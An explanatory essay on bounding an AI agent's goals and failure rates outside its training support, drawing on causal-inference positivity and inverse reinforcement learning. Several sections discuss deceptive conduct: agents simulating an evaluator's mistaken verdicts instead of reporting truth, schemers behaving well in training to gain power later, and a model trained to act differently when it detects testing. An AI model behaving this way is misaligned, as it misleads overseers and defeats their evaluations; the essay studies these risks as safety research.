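# What can be guaranteed about an AI agent's goals outside its training support

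## Positivity, support and the guarantees at stake

An AI agent is any system that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a program that plays video games or a language model that edits files and books flights. Its training support is the set of situations that had a positive probability of appearing during training. Once deployed for actual use, an agent can meet situations outside its training support. Guarantees about its behaviour usually do not cover these situations, because the guarantees assume that every situation in deployment could have appeared in training.

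Guarantees about goals are harder still to obtain. The training objective is the reward or loss used to score the agent in training, while the agent's goal is the utility or reward function that its behaviour is best described as maximising. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent competently pursues something other than the training objective in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as acting optimally for the training objective on every training distribution, but on some new distributions acting optimally for a different objective and scoring very badly on the original one.

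Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions from data, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Statisticians call the missing assumption positivity, or overlap. It requires every case that a conclusion covers to have had a non-zero chance of appearing in the data. Statisticians have methods for checking positivity and for bounding answers when it fails. How well those methods, developed for patients and treatments, apply to agents and goals is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants to guarantee.

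### Two conditions, one name

Researchers who want to know what a drug does for patients of a certain kind need some patients of that kind who took the drug and some who did not. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) states the general requirement that each treatment must have a non-zero probability for every combination of relevant characteristics found in the population.

A small table illustrates how positivity can fail. All fifteen people in one category received the treatment. People of this kind may never go untreated, in which case the violation is structural, and no amount of data would include an untreated case. Or each of them may have a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case the violation is practical, because untreated cases are possible but too rare to appear reliably in the sample. With a 1% chance, a group of fifteen would contain no untreated person about 86%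 of the time. The table looks the same under both explanations, so only background knowledge can distinguish them.

Collecting more data eventually fills a practical gap, at least when the characteristics take only a few values (with a continuous one, such as exact age, some gaps always remain), but it never fills a structural gap. Zivich and colleagues describe this as the difference between identification and estimation. A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. A structural violation destroys identification, so several answers would fit even infinite data. A practical violation leaves the quantity identified but makes estimates of it unstable. Some cases fall between the two. For example, doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, but mistakes happen, so the probability of treatment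 is not exactly zero.

Extending a trial's result to a wider population adds another requirement. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two conditions. Positivity of treatment assignment means that each kind of person in the trial could receive each treatment. Positivity of trial participation means that each kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. Randomisation secures the first condition but not the second, which eligibility rules can violate by excluding some kinds of people in the target population. The trial can include kinds of people whom the target population lacks without violating either condition.

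Some HIV trials admitted only patients whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, fell on one side of a threshold, though doctors treat patients on both sides. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, point out that even knowing exactly how the effect varies on the admitted side gives no information about the other side. Many different curves could extend the known one across the threshold, and the trial data cannot rule out any of them.

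Deployment outside the training support breaks participation positivity. The terms translate as follows.

| Causal inference | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Study or trial | Training |
| Target population | Deployment |
| Kind of person | Situation |
| Treatment | Action |
| Outcome | Behaviour, or failure |

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) states the positivity condition for language models as a requirement that any text with a non-zero probability of appearing in deployment also has a non-zero probability of appearing in training. An agent that responds to current events faces a structural violation, because a training run that ended in June cannot contain a real event from July, however many examples the developers draw. A request in a dialect that makes up one in a million training examples is only a practical violation,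 because the dialect is rare in training but not absent.

Treatment positivity also has a counterpart here, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation leaves no record of what the other actions would have led to. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, therefore assume that the behaviour they observe gives positive probability to every combination of the variables in their model, which they think reasonable if the agent explores for a while before settling on a course of action. Such exploration can fill in missing actions, but not situations that the training environment was unable to produce.

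### Reweighting training failures

When support does hold, a guarantee about deployment has a simple form. Write p(x) for the probability of situation x in training and q(x) for its probability in deployment. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how many times likelier the situation is in deployment than in training. (For continuous situations the formal object is a Radon–Nikodym derivative, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines it.) If f(x) is the probability that the agent fails in situation x, then

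deployment failure rate = average of w(x) · f(x) over training situations.

The p(x) in the training average cancels the p(x) in the denominator of the ratio, leaving the average of f under q. If the ratio never exceeds 5, the deployment failure rate is at most five times the training failure rate, so an agent that fails 1% of the time in training fails at most 5% of the time in deployment.

An agent might receive 90% routine requests and 10% hard ones in training, but an even split in deployment. Hard requests are then five times as likely in deployment as in training, and routine ones a little over half as likely. If the agent fails on a tenth of hard requests and on no routine ones, its failure rate is 1% in training and 5% in deployment, which is exactly the ceiling. If the same 1% of training failures were all on routine requests, the deployment failure rate would be about 0.6%. The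 ceiling covers the worst case, where every failure is on a hard request, so knowing which requests the agent fails on gives a better estimate.

Besides support, the formula requires f(x) to stay the same, so that a given situation leads to failure equally often in training and in deployment. When only the mix of situations changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. For an agent that no longer learns after training, this premise looks plausible, provided that x records everything the agent responds to. Lin and colleagues show why that condition matters. In practice, analysts compute density ratios from a numerical representation of a text, which discards part of the text and omits facts about its author. If the discarded part affects failure and differs between training and deployment, the reweighted figure can be too optimistic even though every ratio looks moderate. Adding the missing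 variable to x restores the premise that f(x) stays the same, but it may also reveal that some values of that variable never occurred in training, in which case the support premise fails.

The analyst must also obtain the ratio somehow. Sensitivity analysis often just assumes a cap on it. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) gives the standard version, in which the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ for a chosen Γ. Such a cap presupposes support, since a situation absent from training has no finite ratio. A cap alone is also not enough for every guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies question-answering systems that must keep their error rate below a threshold while answering at least a set share of queries. It proves that if an analyst knows only the cap, no procedure can certify both requirements across all shifts within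 it, whatever the sample size.

A practical violation of positivity leaves the formula valid but nearly useless. Suppose a situation has a probability of one in a million in training and one in a thousand in deployment, a ratio of 1,000. With a 1% failure rate in training, the ceiling on the deployment failure rate is 1,000 times 1%, which is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out. The estimate is also unreliable, because the situation would be absent from ten thousand training episodes about 99% of the time. If it appeared once and the agent failed, that one failure would get a weight of 1,000.

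When the training probability is exactly zero, the ratio requires division by zero and the formula fails. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) describes the weights as infinite in this case. An analyst who computes the weighted average over the training data will never encounter these infinite weights, because the situations that would carry them are not in the data. The calculation still returns a number, but that number treats the agent as if it never failed outside the support. Rescaling the weights so that they average to one instead treats the agent as if it failed as often outside the support as inside it. Neither figure is based on evidence about the unsupported situations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states more generally that, without sufficient support, an analyst may be unable to estimate the target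 risk consistently unless they make further assumptions.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

When the data and assumptions do not fix one answer, an analyst can still report the full range of answers compatible with them, an approach called partial identification. Khan and colleagues use it to evaluate a decision policy from data that a different policy generated. They split the quantity of interest into a part from supported cases and a part from unsupported cases. The data identify only the first part, so they estimate it as usual and bound the second.

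The no-assumption bounds are the simplest version. They let each unseen outcome take any possible value. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, trace the idea to the economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins, who arrived at such bounds independently around 1990. For an agent that either fails or does not, the arithmetic is short. Suppose 95% of deployment traffic lies inside the training support and the agent fails on 1% of it. The other 5% lies outside, and the agent's failure rate there is some unknown number r between 0 and 1. Then

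total failure rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × r,

which runs from 0.95% when r is 0 to 5.95% when r is 1. Over a million tasks, the agent fails somewhere between 9,500 and 59,500 times.

The range is five percentage points wide, equal to the unsupported share. More training data from the same source would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not reduce those five points. For every value in the range, some possible behaviour of the agent produces that value and fits all the data, so only new assumptions or new kinds of data can narrow the range. For example, one could assume a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the failure rate can change between nearby situations.

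The term "no-assumption" is slightly too strong, because the calculation still assumes that the agent behaves in supported situations as it did in training, and that someone knows the unsupported share is 5%, which requires a fair picture of deployment traffic. The outcome being measured must also have a known maximum. This holds if we measure only whether a failure occurs, but the damage from a failure may have no known maximum. If a single unsupported case could cause unlimited harm, average harm has no upper bound, however small the unsupported share is.

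How informative these bounds are depends on the size of the unsupported share. The original bounds of Manski and Robins also allowed for unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome, so they could never rule out that a treatment had no effect. Susmann and colleagues show that when positivity is the only assumption that fails, bounds on a treatment's average effect can exclude zero if the unsupported group is small relative to the effect in everyone else. They also let the analyst treat very rare cases as unsupported, which widens the range a little but removes the cases with enormous weights. In simulations with practical positivity violations, the resulting intervals were shorter than conventional confidence intervals and contained the true effect more reliably. An AI developer would similarly need to decide whether an upper bound of 5.95% is tolerable. If half of deployment traffic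 were unsupported, the upper bound would exceed 50% and be almost useless.

Even in the favourable case, the range of 0.95% to 5.95% is only for the average failure rate over all traffic. Within the unsupported 5%, the failure rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. If that 5% includes the situations that matter most, such as the first time an agent has access to a system it never had in training, a low average gives little assurance about them.

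### Failures, actions and goals

The methods above most directly bound average failure in deployment, which is only one of three guarantees a developer might want.

A guarantee can instead concern particular actions in a specific situation, without averaging over the inputs the agent receives. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable after a change in its environment if an outside observer can prove that there is at least one decision the agent will not take. The proof must hold for every internal world model consistent with the agent's observed behaviour. This is a valuable safety property if the excluded decision is dangerous.

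The guarantee can instead concern the goals that the agent may have. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, provides a natural way to represent these goals as the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set as all the objectives that an expert demonstrator may be optimising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to imperfect demonstrators by including every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. A guarantee about goals would show that every goal in the set is acceptable.

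A bound on one of these quantities does not necessarily bound another. If an agent fails 1% of the time, its failures might be many different harmless mistakes, or they might all be deletions of a user's files. Ruling out file deletion does not bound the failure rate, since the agent may fail in other ways. It also does not determine the agent's goal, because agents with very different goals can have the same reason to avoid a particular action.

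Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict its behaviour, which depends on what the agent believes and how well it optimises. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical agent whose objective is known and whose beliefs about its treatments are accurate in training. Two internal models are consistent with everything the agent does in training, but they imply opposite treatments once patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

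The step from a low failure rate to an acceptable goal is the most relevant to goal misgeneralisation, and it is weak. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent trained to say whether code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. The agent could aim to give correct labels or to predict the engineer's labels, and the failure rate would be the same under either goal on all code that the engineer judges correctly. Suppose the code that the engineer misjudges makes up the unsupported 5% of traffic. The choice between the two goals can then change the average failure rate by at most five percentage points. But the agent's behaviour on that 5% is all that distinguishes the goals, so no amount of evidence from the other 95% can show which one it has without an assumption that connects the two regions.

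## The case that training behaviour leaves the goal open

The code-checking agent is one case of a general problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can leave an agent with either of two goals whenever both require the same behaviour throughout training. Their result is the most precise version of the pessimistic view that no amount of good behaviour in training can guarantee an agent's goal in new situations.

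### Ambiguous environments

The proof represents the agent's environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct influences between them. Some nodes stand for facts about the world, some for the agent's decisions and some for its utility, which during training is the training objective. The arrows into a decision come from everything the agent observes before making it.

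One of the paper's examples is an agent that answers questions about the weather and observes readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences those readings, but neither the agent nor its developers observe it directly. Since the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine, they cannot make the reward depend on whether the answer is true, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

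In this framework, a shift is an intervention that replaces the probability distributions of some variables and leaves the others as they were. If the weather agent moves to a hotter country, temperature readings that averaged 10°C might average 20°C. If the wind gauge jams, it reads "no wind" whatever the weather. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift, and it is robustly capable if all those policies are optimal. Training usually covers only a small part of the possible distributions.

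Let U be the training objective and V some other utility function. The training environment is ambiguous between U and V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. V substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U. (The paper sets no numerical threshold for "very badly".)

Lemma 1 combines these definitions. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U on all the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralises. The proof is short:

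1. Take an agent that is optimal for V on every distribution, inside and outside training.
2. On each training distribution its policy is optimal for V, and therefore, by ambiguity, optimal for U as well.
3. The agent is thus one of those that the training strategy may output.
4. Because V substantially diverges from U, there is a distribution on which every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U. This cannot be a training distribution, since there the same policies are optimal for U.
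5. On that distribution the agent competently pursues V and does very badly on U, which is what goal misgeneralisation means.

The agent in this proof also has accurate beliefs about the world, so teaching it more facts would not correct its goal. Bellot and colleagues, by contrast, construct a medical agent whose objective is known but whose beliefs leave its behaviour undetermined.

Lemma 1 does not mention support, but ambiguity is most harmful where support is missing. When an agent makes a single decision after an observation, its best action is the one with the highest expected utility given that observation. If a shift changes only how often each observation occurs, these expected utilities stay the same, so U and V still agree on every observation that training supported. They can diverge only if the shift brings observations that training could not produce or changes what familiar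 observations indicate. The jammed gauge is an example of the second kind of shift. While the gauge works, reporting the wind and repeating the reading are the same policy. After it jams, "no wind" is still a familiar reading, but that reading during a gale may have had zero probability in training.

### A fallible engineer

The code-checking agent's two possible goals lead to these answers:

| Code | "Say what is correct" | "Say what the engineer would judge correct" |
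|---|---|---|
| Plainly working | Correct | Correct |
| Plainly broken | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtly broken | Incorrect | Correct |

The engineer misses subtle faults, so the answers differ only in the last row. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the engineer's answers. They can prove different things about such agents depending on whether training includes subtly broken code.

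Suppose an engineer labels an agent's training snippets. Theorem 5.1 applies if the engineer makes learnable mistakes, meaning that on some training distribution the agent's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If 2% of the snippets are subtly broken and the engineer passes all of them, an agent that spots the faults and reports them matches the labels 98% of the time. An evaluation simulator, which reports the verdict it expects from the engineer, matches them 100% of the time. No honest policy is then optimal, so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the facts and the answer affects only the reward. If the engineer instead mislabels a random 2% of snippets, the agent cannot predict which ones, so telling the truth remains the best way to match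 the labels.

Suppose the developers leave subtly broken code out of training, so that every training label is right. By Theorem 5.2, the training strategy may still output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the engineer never errs on the training distributions but errs on some other distribution, and if the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The proof applies Lemma 1 to the two goals in the table.

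Theorem 5.1 describes a failure that is guaranteed to happen inside the training support. This failure is not goal misgeneralisation, since the agent does exactly what the training objective rewards, and developers could discover it by having better engineers recheck the labels. Theorem 5.2 describes a possible failure outside the training distributions, where there are no labels to recheck. The theorem gives no probability for this failure. It would hold whether training produced an evaluation simulator every time or once in a million runs, so it rules out certainty that the agent is honest but not high confidence.

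Developers can sometimes get around both theorems by finding another way to learn the truth. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until 1846, when Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope. Similarly, a crash may reveal subtle faults in code months later, and developers can then train on those snippets with correct labels. The new training data would distinguish the two goals in the table, but other pairs of goals could still agree on the larger training set.

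### From "may" to "will"

The conclusion of Lemma 1 depends mostly on the premise that training may output any agent that is optimal in training. Given that premise, a single such agent with a bad goal is enough to prove the conclusion. The premise is also partly about what developers know, because Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". A strategy that in fact always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent until its developers had grounds to rule out the alternative.

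Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. This process reaches some solutions far more readily than others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias, so the agent it produces is not a random draw from all those that fit the training behaviour. Researchers have long disagreed, in a debate over counting arguments, about whether this bias is reassuring.

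Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a counting argument about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could give a system reason to scheme, but a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So among systems that do well in training, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. In the strict version, this means training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

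Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise at all. They consider a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right fails on the rest, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems. Networks can also learn bad solutions, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In one of their examples, ordinary training ended at 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though there were nearby solutions with less than 53%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of bad solutions does not show how likely training is to find one, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps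 0.1% or less.

Critics replied in the essay's comments that one should count the network's parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes added that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so good training performance rules out hardly any goals. If he is right, the training behaviour of such systems is compatible with many more goals than the two in the table. Byrnes accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is not a realistic possibility.

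Any count of possible goals depends on how one imagines a goal being drawn. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The phrase "random goal" likewise leaves out how the goal is drawn. One commenter objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of describing goals. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about descriptions of goals, and added that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse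 would give it legs, yet evolution selects for legs.

This seems a good answer to the strict counting argument. It does not provide a guarantee, however, because Lemma 1 needs only one bad goal that training has not ruled out. The rules of probability show what an inductive bias can contribute. For any two goals U and V,

odds of U over V after training = odds before training × (probability of the observed behaviour under U ÷ probability under V).

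The odds before training reflect only what one knows about the training process. If the environment is ambiguous, and the agent would choose between equally good actions in the same way under either goal, the fraction in brackets equals 1. An inductive bias that makes U 99 times as likely as V therefore gives odds of 99 to 1 both before the first training example and after the millionth. Such a bias could justify a lot of confidence in U, but that confidence would come entirely from knowing about the bias, not from the agent's good behaviour in training.

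The successes of deep learning give only limited support for a bias towards the right goal. In the addition example, any of the 100 million problems could presumably have been among the 992, so the gaps in the data were practical violations of positivity, and the networks filled them well. Subtly broken code that nobody can label correctly is a structural gap. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that a network's accuracy on new data of the same kind as its training data predicts its accuracy on test sets that look fairly different. This is evidence that skills carry over to unfamiliar data, but the researchers needed correct labels for those data to measure it. The finding does not show whether a network that can predict both the truth and the engineer's opinion will report the truth when the two differ. A bias towards simple solutions might favour either, depending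 on which one the network already represents more easily.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) state in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a model generalises correctly if its inductive bias matches the structure of the world, but that a preference for simplicity can also produce mistakes. For example, a vision model trained on natural photographs may learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. The claim that the bias matches the world outside the training support is an assumption, just as a Lipschitz bound is. Developers may have good reasons to believe it, including evidence from similar networks, but training behaviour that fits both goals cannot confirm it.

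Belrose and Pope also object that the question of an agent's true goal may have no answer. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, in a world where small black dots are quite often flies. In their view, goals are only a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and training needs to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". This objection does not affect Lemma 1, which distinguishes goals only by the behaviour that is optimal for them. The frog's two goals would lead to different behaviour in a pond full of black pellets. Good behaviour in training is reassuring about likely scenarios only if those scenarios were in the training support, which is the positivity assumption again.

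### Testing and verification

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a similar argument about testing an agent after training. An evaluator sees the agent's behaviour on a finite set of interactions, and the agent may respond to clues that it is being tested. The theorem also assumes that two hypotheses about the agent's alignment predict the same behaviour on every interaction in the test but different behaviour elsewhere. Each possible test result then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no test of this kind can distinguish them. The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist, and the proof would also hold for agents that ignore clues about testing. Santos-Grueiro notes that inductive biases or other constraints could determine behaviour outside the test, in which case the assumption might fail.

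Agents that fail at almost the same rate in testing can fail at very different rates in untested cases. In one simulation, two agents cross a grid containing deadly lava, and during testing the bridge over the lava always has visible guardrails. One agent avoids the lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. If half of deployment falls outside the test support, the no-assumption bounds on the failure rate run from almost 0% to just over 50%, so these two agents nearly span that range.

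Santos-Grueiro specified both agents in advance, so the simulation shows that such a pair can exist, but not how often training would produce the reckless one. The paper's experiment with a language model, Llama 3.2, has the same limit, because Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to give one label when its instructions signalled a test and another when they signalled deployment. The model gave the intended label every time on new prompts, but only 15.9% of the time when the signals were reworded.

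The paper also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. The difference in its action frequencies is at most √(2I), where I is the information its observations carry about which setting it is in, so an agent that cannot tell the two apart must behave the same in both. This limit helps little when support is missing, because an observation that testing could never produce reveals that the agent is in deployment. If 5% of deployment traffic is unsupported and the rest is unchanged, I is about 0.018 and the limit is about 19 percentage points, while the no-assumption bounds are only five points wide.

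*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) defends the broader claim that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in open-ended deployment. It also argues that human values do not supply a single fixed target and that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. Großmann bases the claim about guarantees partly on the argument that finite feedback does not determine what a system learns, as in Lemma 1, and partly on computational complexity. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. This problem is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. It is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, which means that no method can solve every case.

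Computational difficulty is a separate obstacle from ambiguity. When two goals fit all the observed behaviour, even unlimited computing power could not choose between them, because the necessary evidence is missing. The complexity results apply even to an analyst who has a complete copy of the network and can run it on any input, including inputs outside the training support. Because they are worst-case results, they rule out a general procedure that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular one.

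Großmann acknowledges this but considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee, partly because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that a formal verifier could provide quantitative safety guarantees if its model of the world were accurate enough. "Not solvable" in the title therefore means that there is no guarantee for open-ended deployment without assumptions about the world where the system will operate.

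## Bounds from every reward function that fits the data

Lemma 1 requires only one bad goal that fits the training behaviour. An analyst who cannot rule out such goals can instead keep every goal that fits and work out how bad the worst would be, which is partial identification applied to goals. The resulting guarantee holds as long as the true goal is among those kept.

### The feasible reward set

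Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible, and inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. Researchers usually call the observed party the expert. Its policy, written π_E, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state of its environment. Let J(π, r) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under reward function r. If the expert acts optimally, the feasible reward set contains

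every r for which J(π_E, r) = the maximum of J(π, r) over all policies π.

The all-zero reward function always fits the data, because every policy earns zero under it and the expert's policy is therefore as good as any other. So no amount of observing an expert's behaviour can prove that it has a goal.

*Reward Compatibility* replaces yes-or-no membership in the feasible set with a score, the gap between the best possible J and the expert's J under a candidate reward function. A gap of zero means the candidate is in the feasible set, and a small gap is consistent with an expert who makes small mistakes. One reason for the change is that learning the whole set takes more samples as the number of states grows, even when rewards and dynamics have a simple linear structure. An algorithm can score one candidate at a time without describing the whole set. A language model's states include every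 text it might read, so scoring candidates looks like the only practical option there.

### Human preferences and AI goals

Most of this research observes humans to learn what they want, so that a machine can provide it. For a guarantee against goal misgeneralisation, we would instead observe the AI and treat its own goal as the unknown reward function. For example, *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained with human feedback, to reconstruct the reward implicit in their training. Giving special weight to failures sharpens the reconstruction, but the paper notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also recommends inverse reinforcement learning for probing the reward models used in such training.

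The feasible set is defined the same way whether the unknown reward function is a human's or an AI's, but the worst case is different. Someone choosing on behalf of a human whose preferences are unknown can pick an option that is tolerable under every reward function in the set, but an AI whose goal is unknown chooses for itself and pursues whichever goal it has.

The effect of keeping the all-zero reward function in the set depends on whether the set describes a human's preferences or an AI's goals. A human with this reward function is indifferent to everything and cannot be disappointed, so including it does not make the worst case any worse. But an AI with this reward function might do anything, including wiping a disk, since all behaviour is optimal for it. The worst case is then as bad as possible, so an analyst of AI goals needs a further assumption that excludes the all-zero function.

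### What missing coverage does

If an optimal expert always takes action a in some state, the analyst can conclude that any other action b is worth no more than a, counting both immediate and later rewards. The data don't show how large the difference is, so b may be almost as good as a or disastrous.

The data constrain rewards even less at states that the expert never visits. The only requirement is that no detour through such a state be better than the expert's own route. If no route in the training environment leads to a state, the data don't constrain its reward at all. This lack of access is a structural violation of positivity, and it allows the pairs of goals that make an environment ambiguous in the sense of Lemma 1.

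An expert that takes every action some of the time, a condition called treatment positivity, reveals more. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers agents that choose at random but favour actions with higher value. If such an agent takes action a three times as often as action b, then a is worth more than b by the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.1), on a scale set by the agent's randomness. The data therefore give an equation for the difference in value, rather than an inequality. The note restates a 2002 theorem by Magnac and Thesmar that this behaviour fixes the reward function up to a "potential", a number attached to each state that the agent gains on entering and loses on leaving. A potential never changes which action is best. Treatment positivity thus removes most of the ambiguity, at least within one environment whose dynamics the analyst knows.

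*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that much less carries over to a different environment when rewards depend on an action's outcome. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other, so the expert's behaviour fits both reward functions equally well. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the first average stays at 0 but the second becomes 20. Both outcomes were in the training support and the density ratio never exceeds 1.02, but an agent with the second reward function might now change its behaviour completely.

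Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that after any change in the dynamics, however slight, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as the paper's measure allows. That measure ignores the overall size of rewards, so the result sometimes sounds worse than it is. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the shift from 50% to 51% can change an action's average reward by at most 0.02. Any guarantee of this kind therefore depends heavily on a cap on rewards, as the no-assumption bounds depend on a cap on damage.

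### A subset and a superset

Often an analyst has a fixed dataset and no way to explore further. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that the feasible set is then impossible to learn without full coverage, even from infinite data. Whether a reward function makes the expert optimal depends on where the untried actions lead, and the data do not show this. They propose learning two other sets:

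- The subset contains the reward functions that make the expert optimal under every model of the environment that fits the data.
- The superset contains those that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learnable sets enclose it more tightly. With full coverage all three coincide.

For example, an expert may always walk down a corridor and never open a side door. One candidate reward function gives 0.5 for the corridor and 1 for reaching a vault. Under this reward function, the expert was right to walk on if the door leads to an empty cupboard, but not if it leads to the vault, so the candidate belongs to the superset but not the subset. A candidate that gives 0.5 for the corridor and at most 0.5 for anywhere else belongs to both.

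With finite data, the estimates of both sets contain sampling error. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO allows for this by shrinking the subset and enlarging the superset until the true feasible set lies between them with a chosen probability. It can then classify any proposed reward function as compatible with the expert, incompatible, or undecided. More data of the same kind will settle the cases that are undecided because of sampling error, but not those that depend on what is behind the door.

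A guarantee about an AI's goal has to use the superset, because the actual goal may be one of the undecided candidates. (The agent's beliefs about where its actions lead are also unknown, and Bellot and colleagues bound them separately.) The subset is useful to someone who needs a reward function that certainly explains the expert, but it can be very restrictive. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the only data come from an expert who never varies its actions, every reward function in the subset gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, so none can describe a chess player who sacrifices a piece to win later. Data from a more exploratory policy, showing where the alternatives lead, can remove this restriction.

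### Choosing against the worst reward function

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) presents a method for making decisions using the feasible set. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward function, such as that a certain demonstration is optimal or that one route is no better than another. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint, so extra feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it.

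The analyst must also specify an application, meaning a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x) that each output would incur if r were the true reward function. In planning, for instance, the output is a policy and the loss is its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Most existing algorithms pick one reward function from the feasible set more or less arbitrarily and then choose the best output for it. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x that minimises

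the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

The resulting worst-case loss is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. The same feedback can be informative enough for imitating an expert but not for planning in a new environment. If the worst-case loss is too high, the analyst must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. An analyst knows that option A is worth 0.7 and has never seen option C. The regrets are:

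| | If C is worth 0 | If C is worth 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Choose C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The method chooses A, and the uninformativeness is 0.3. Choosing at random, with a 70% chance of A, would lower the worst-case average regret to 0.21, although a run that chose C could still lose 0.7. More data about A would not help, but feedback about C could. If an optimal expert chose A over C, then C is worth at most 0.7 and choosing A carries no regret.

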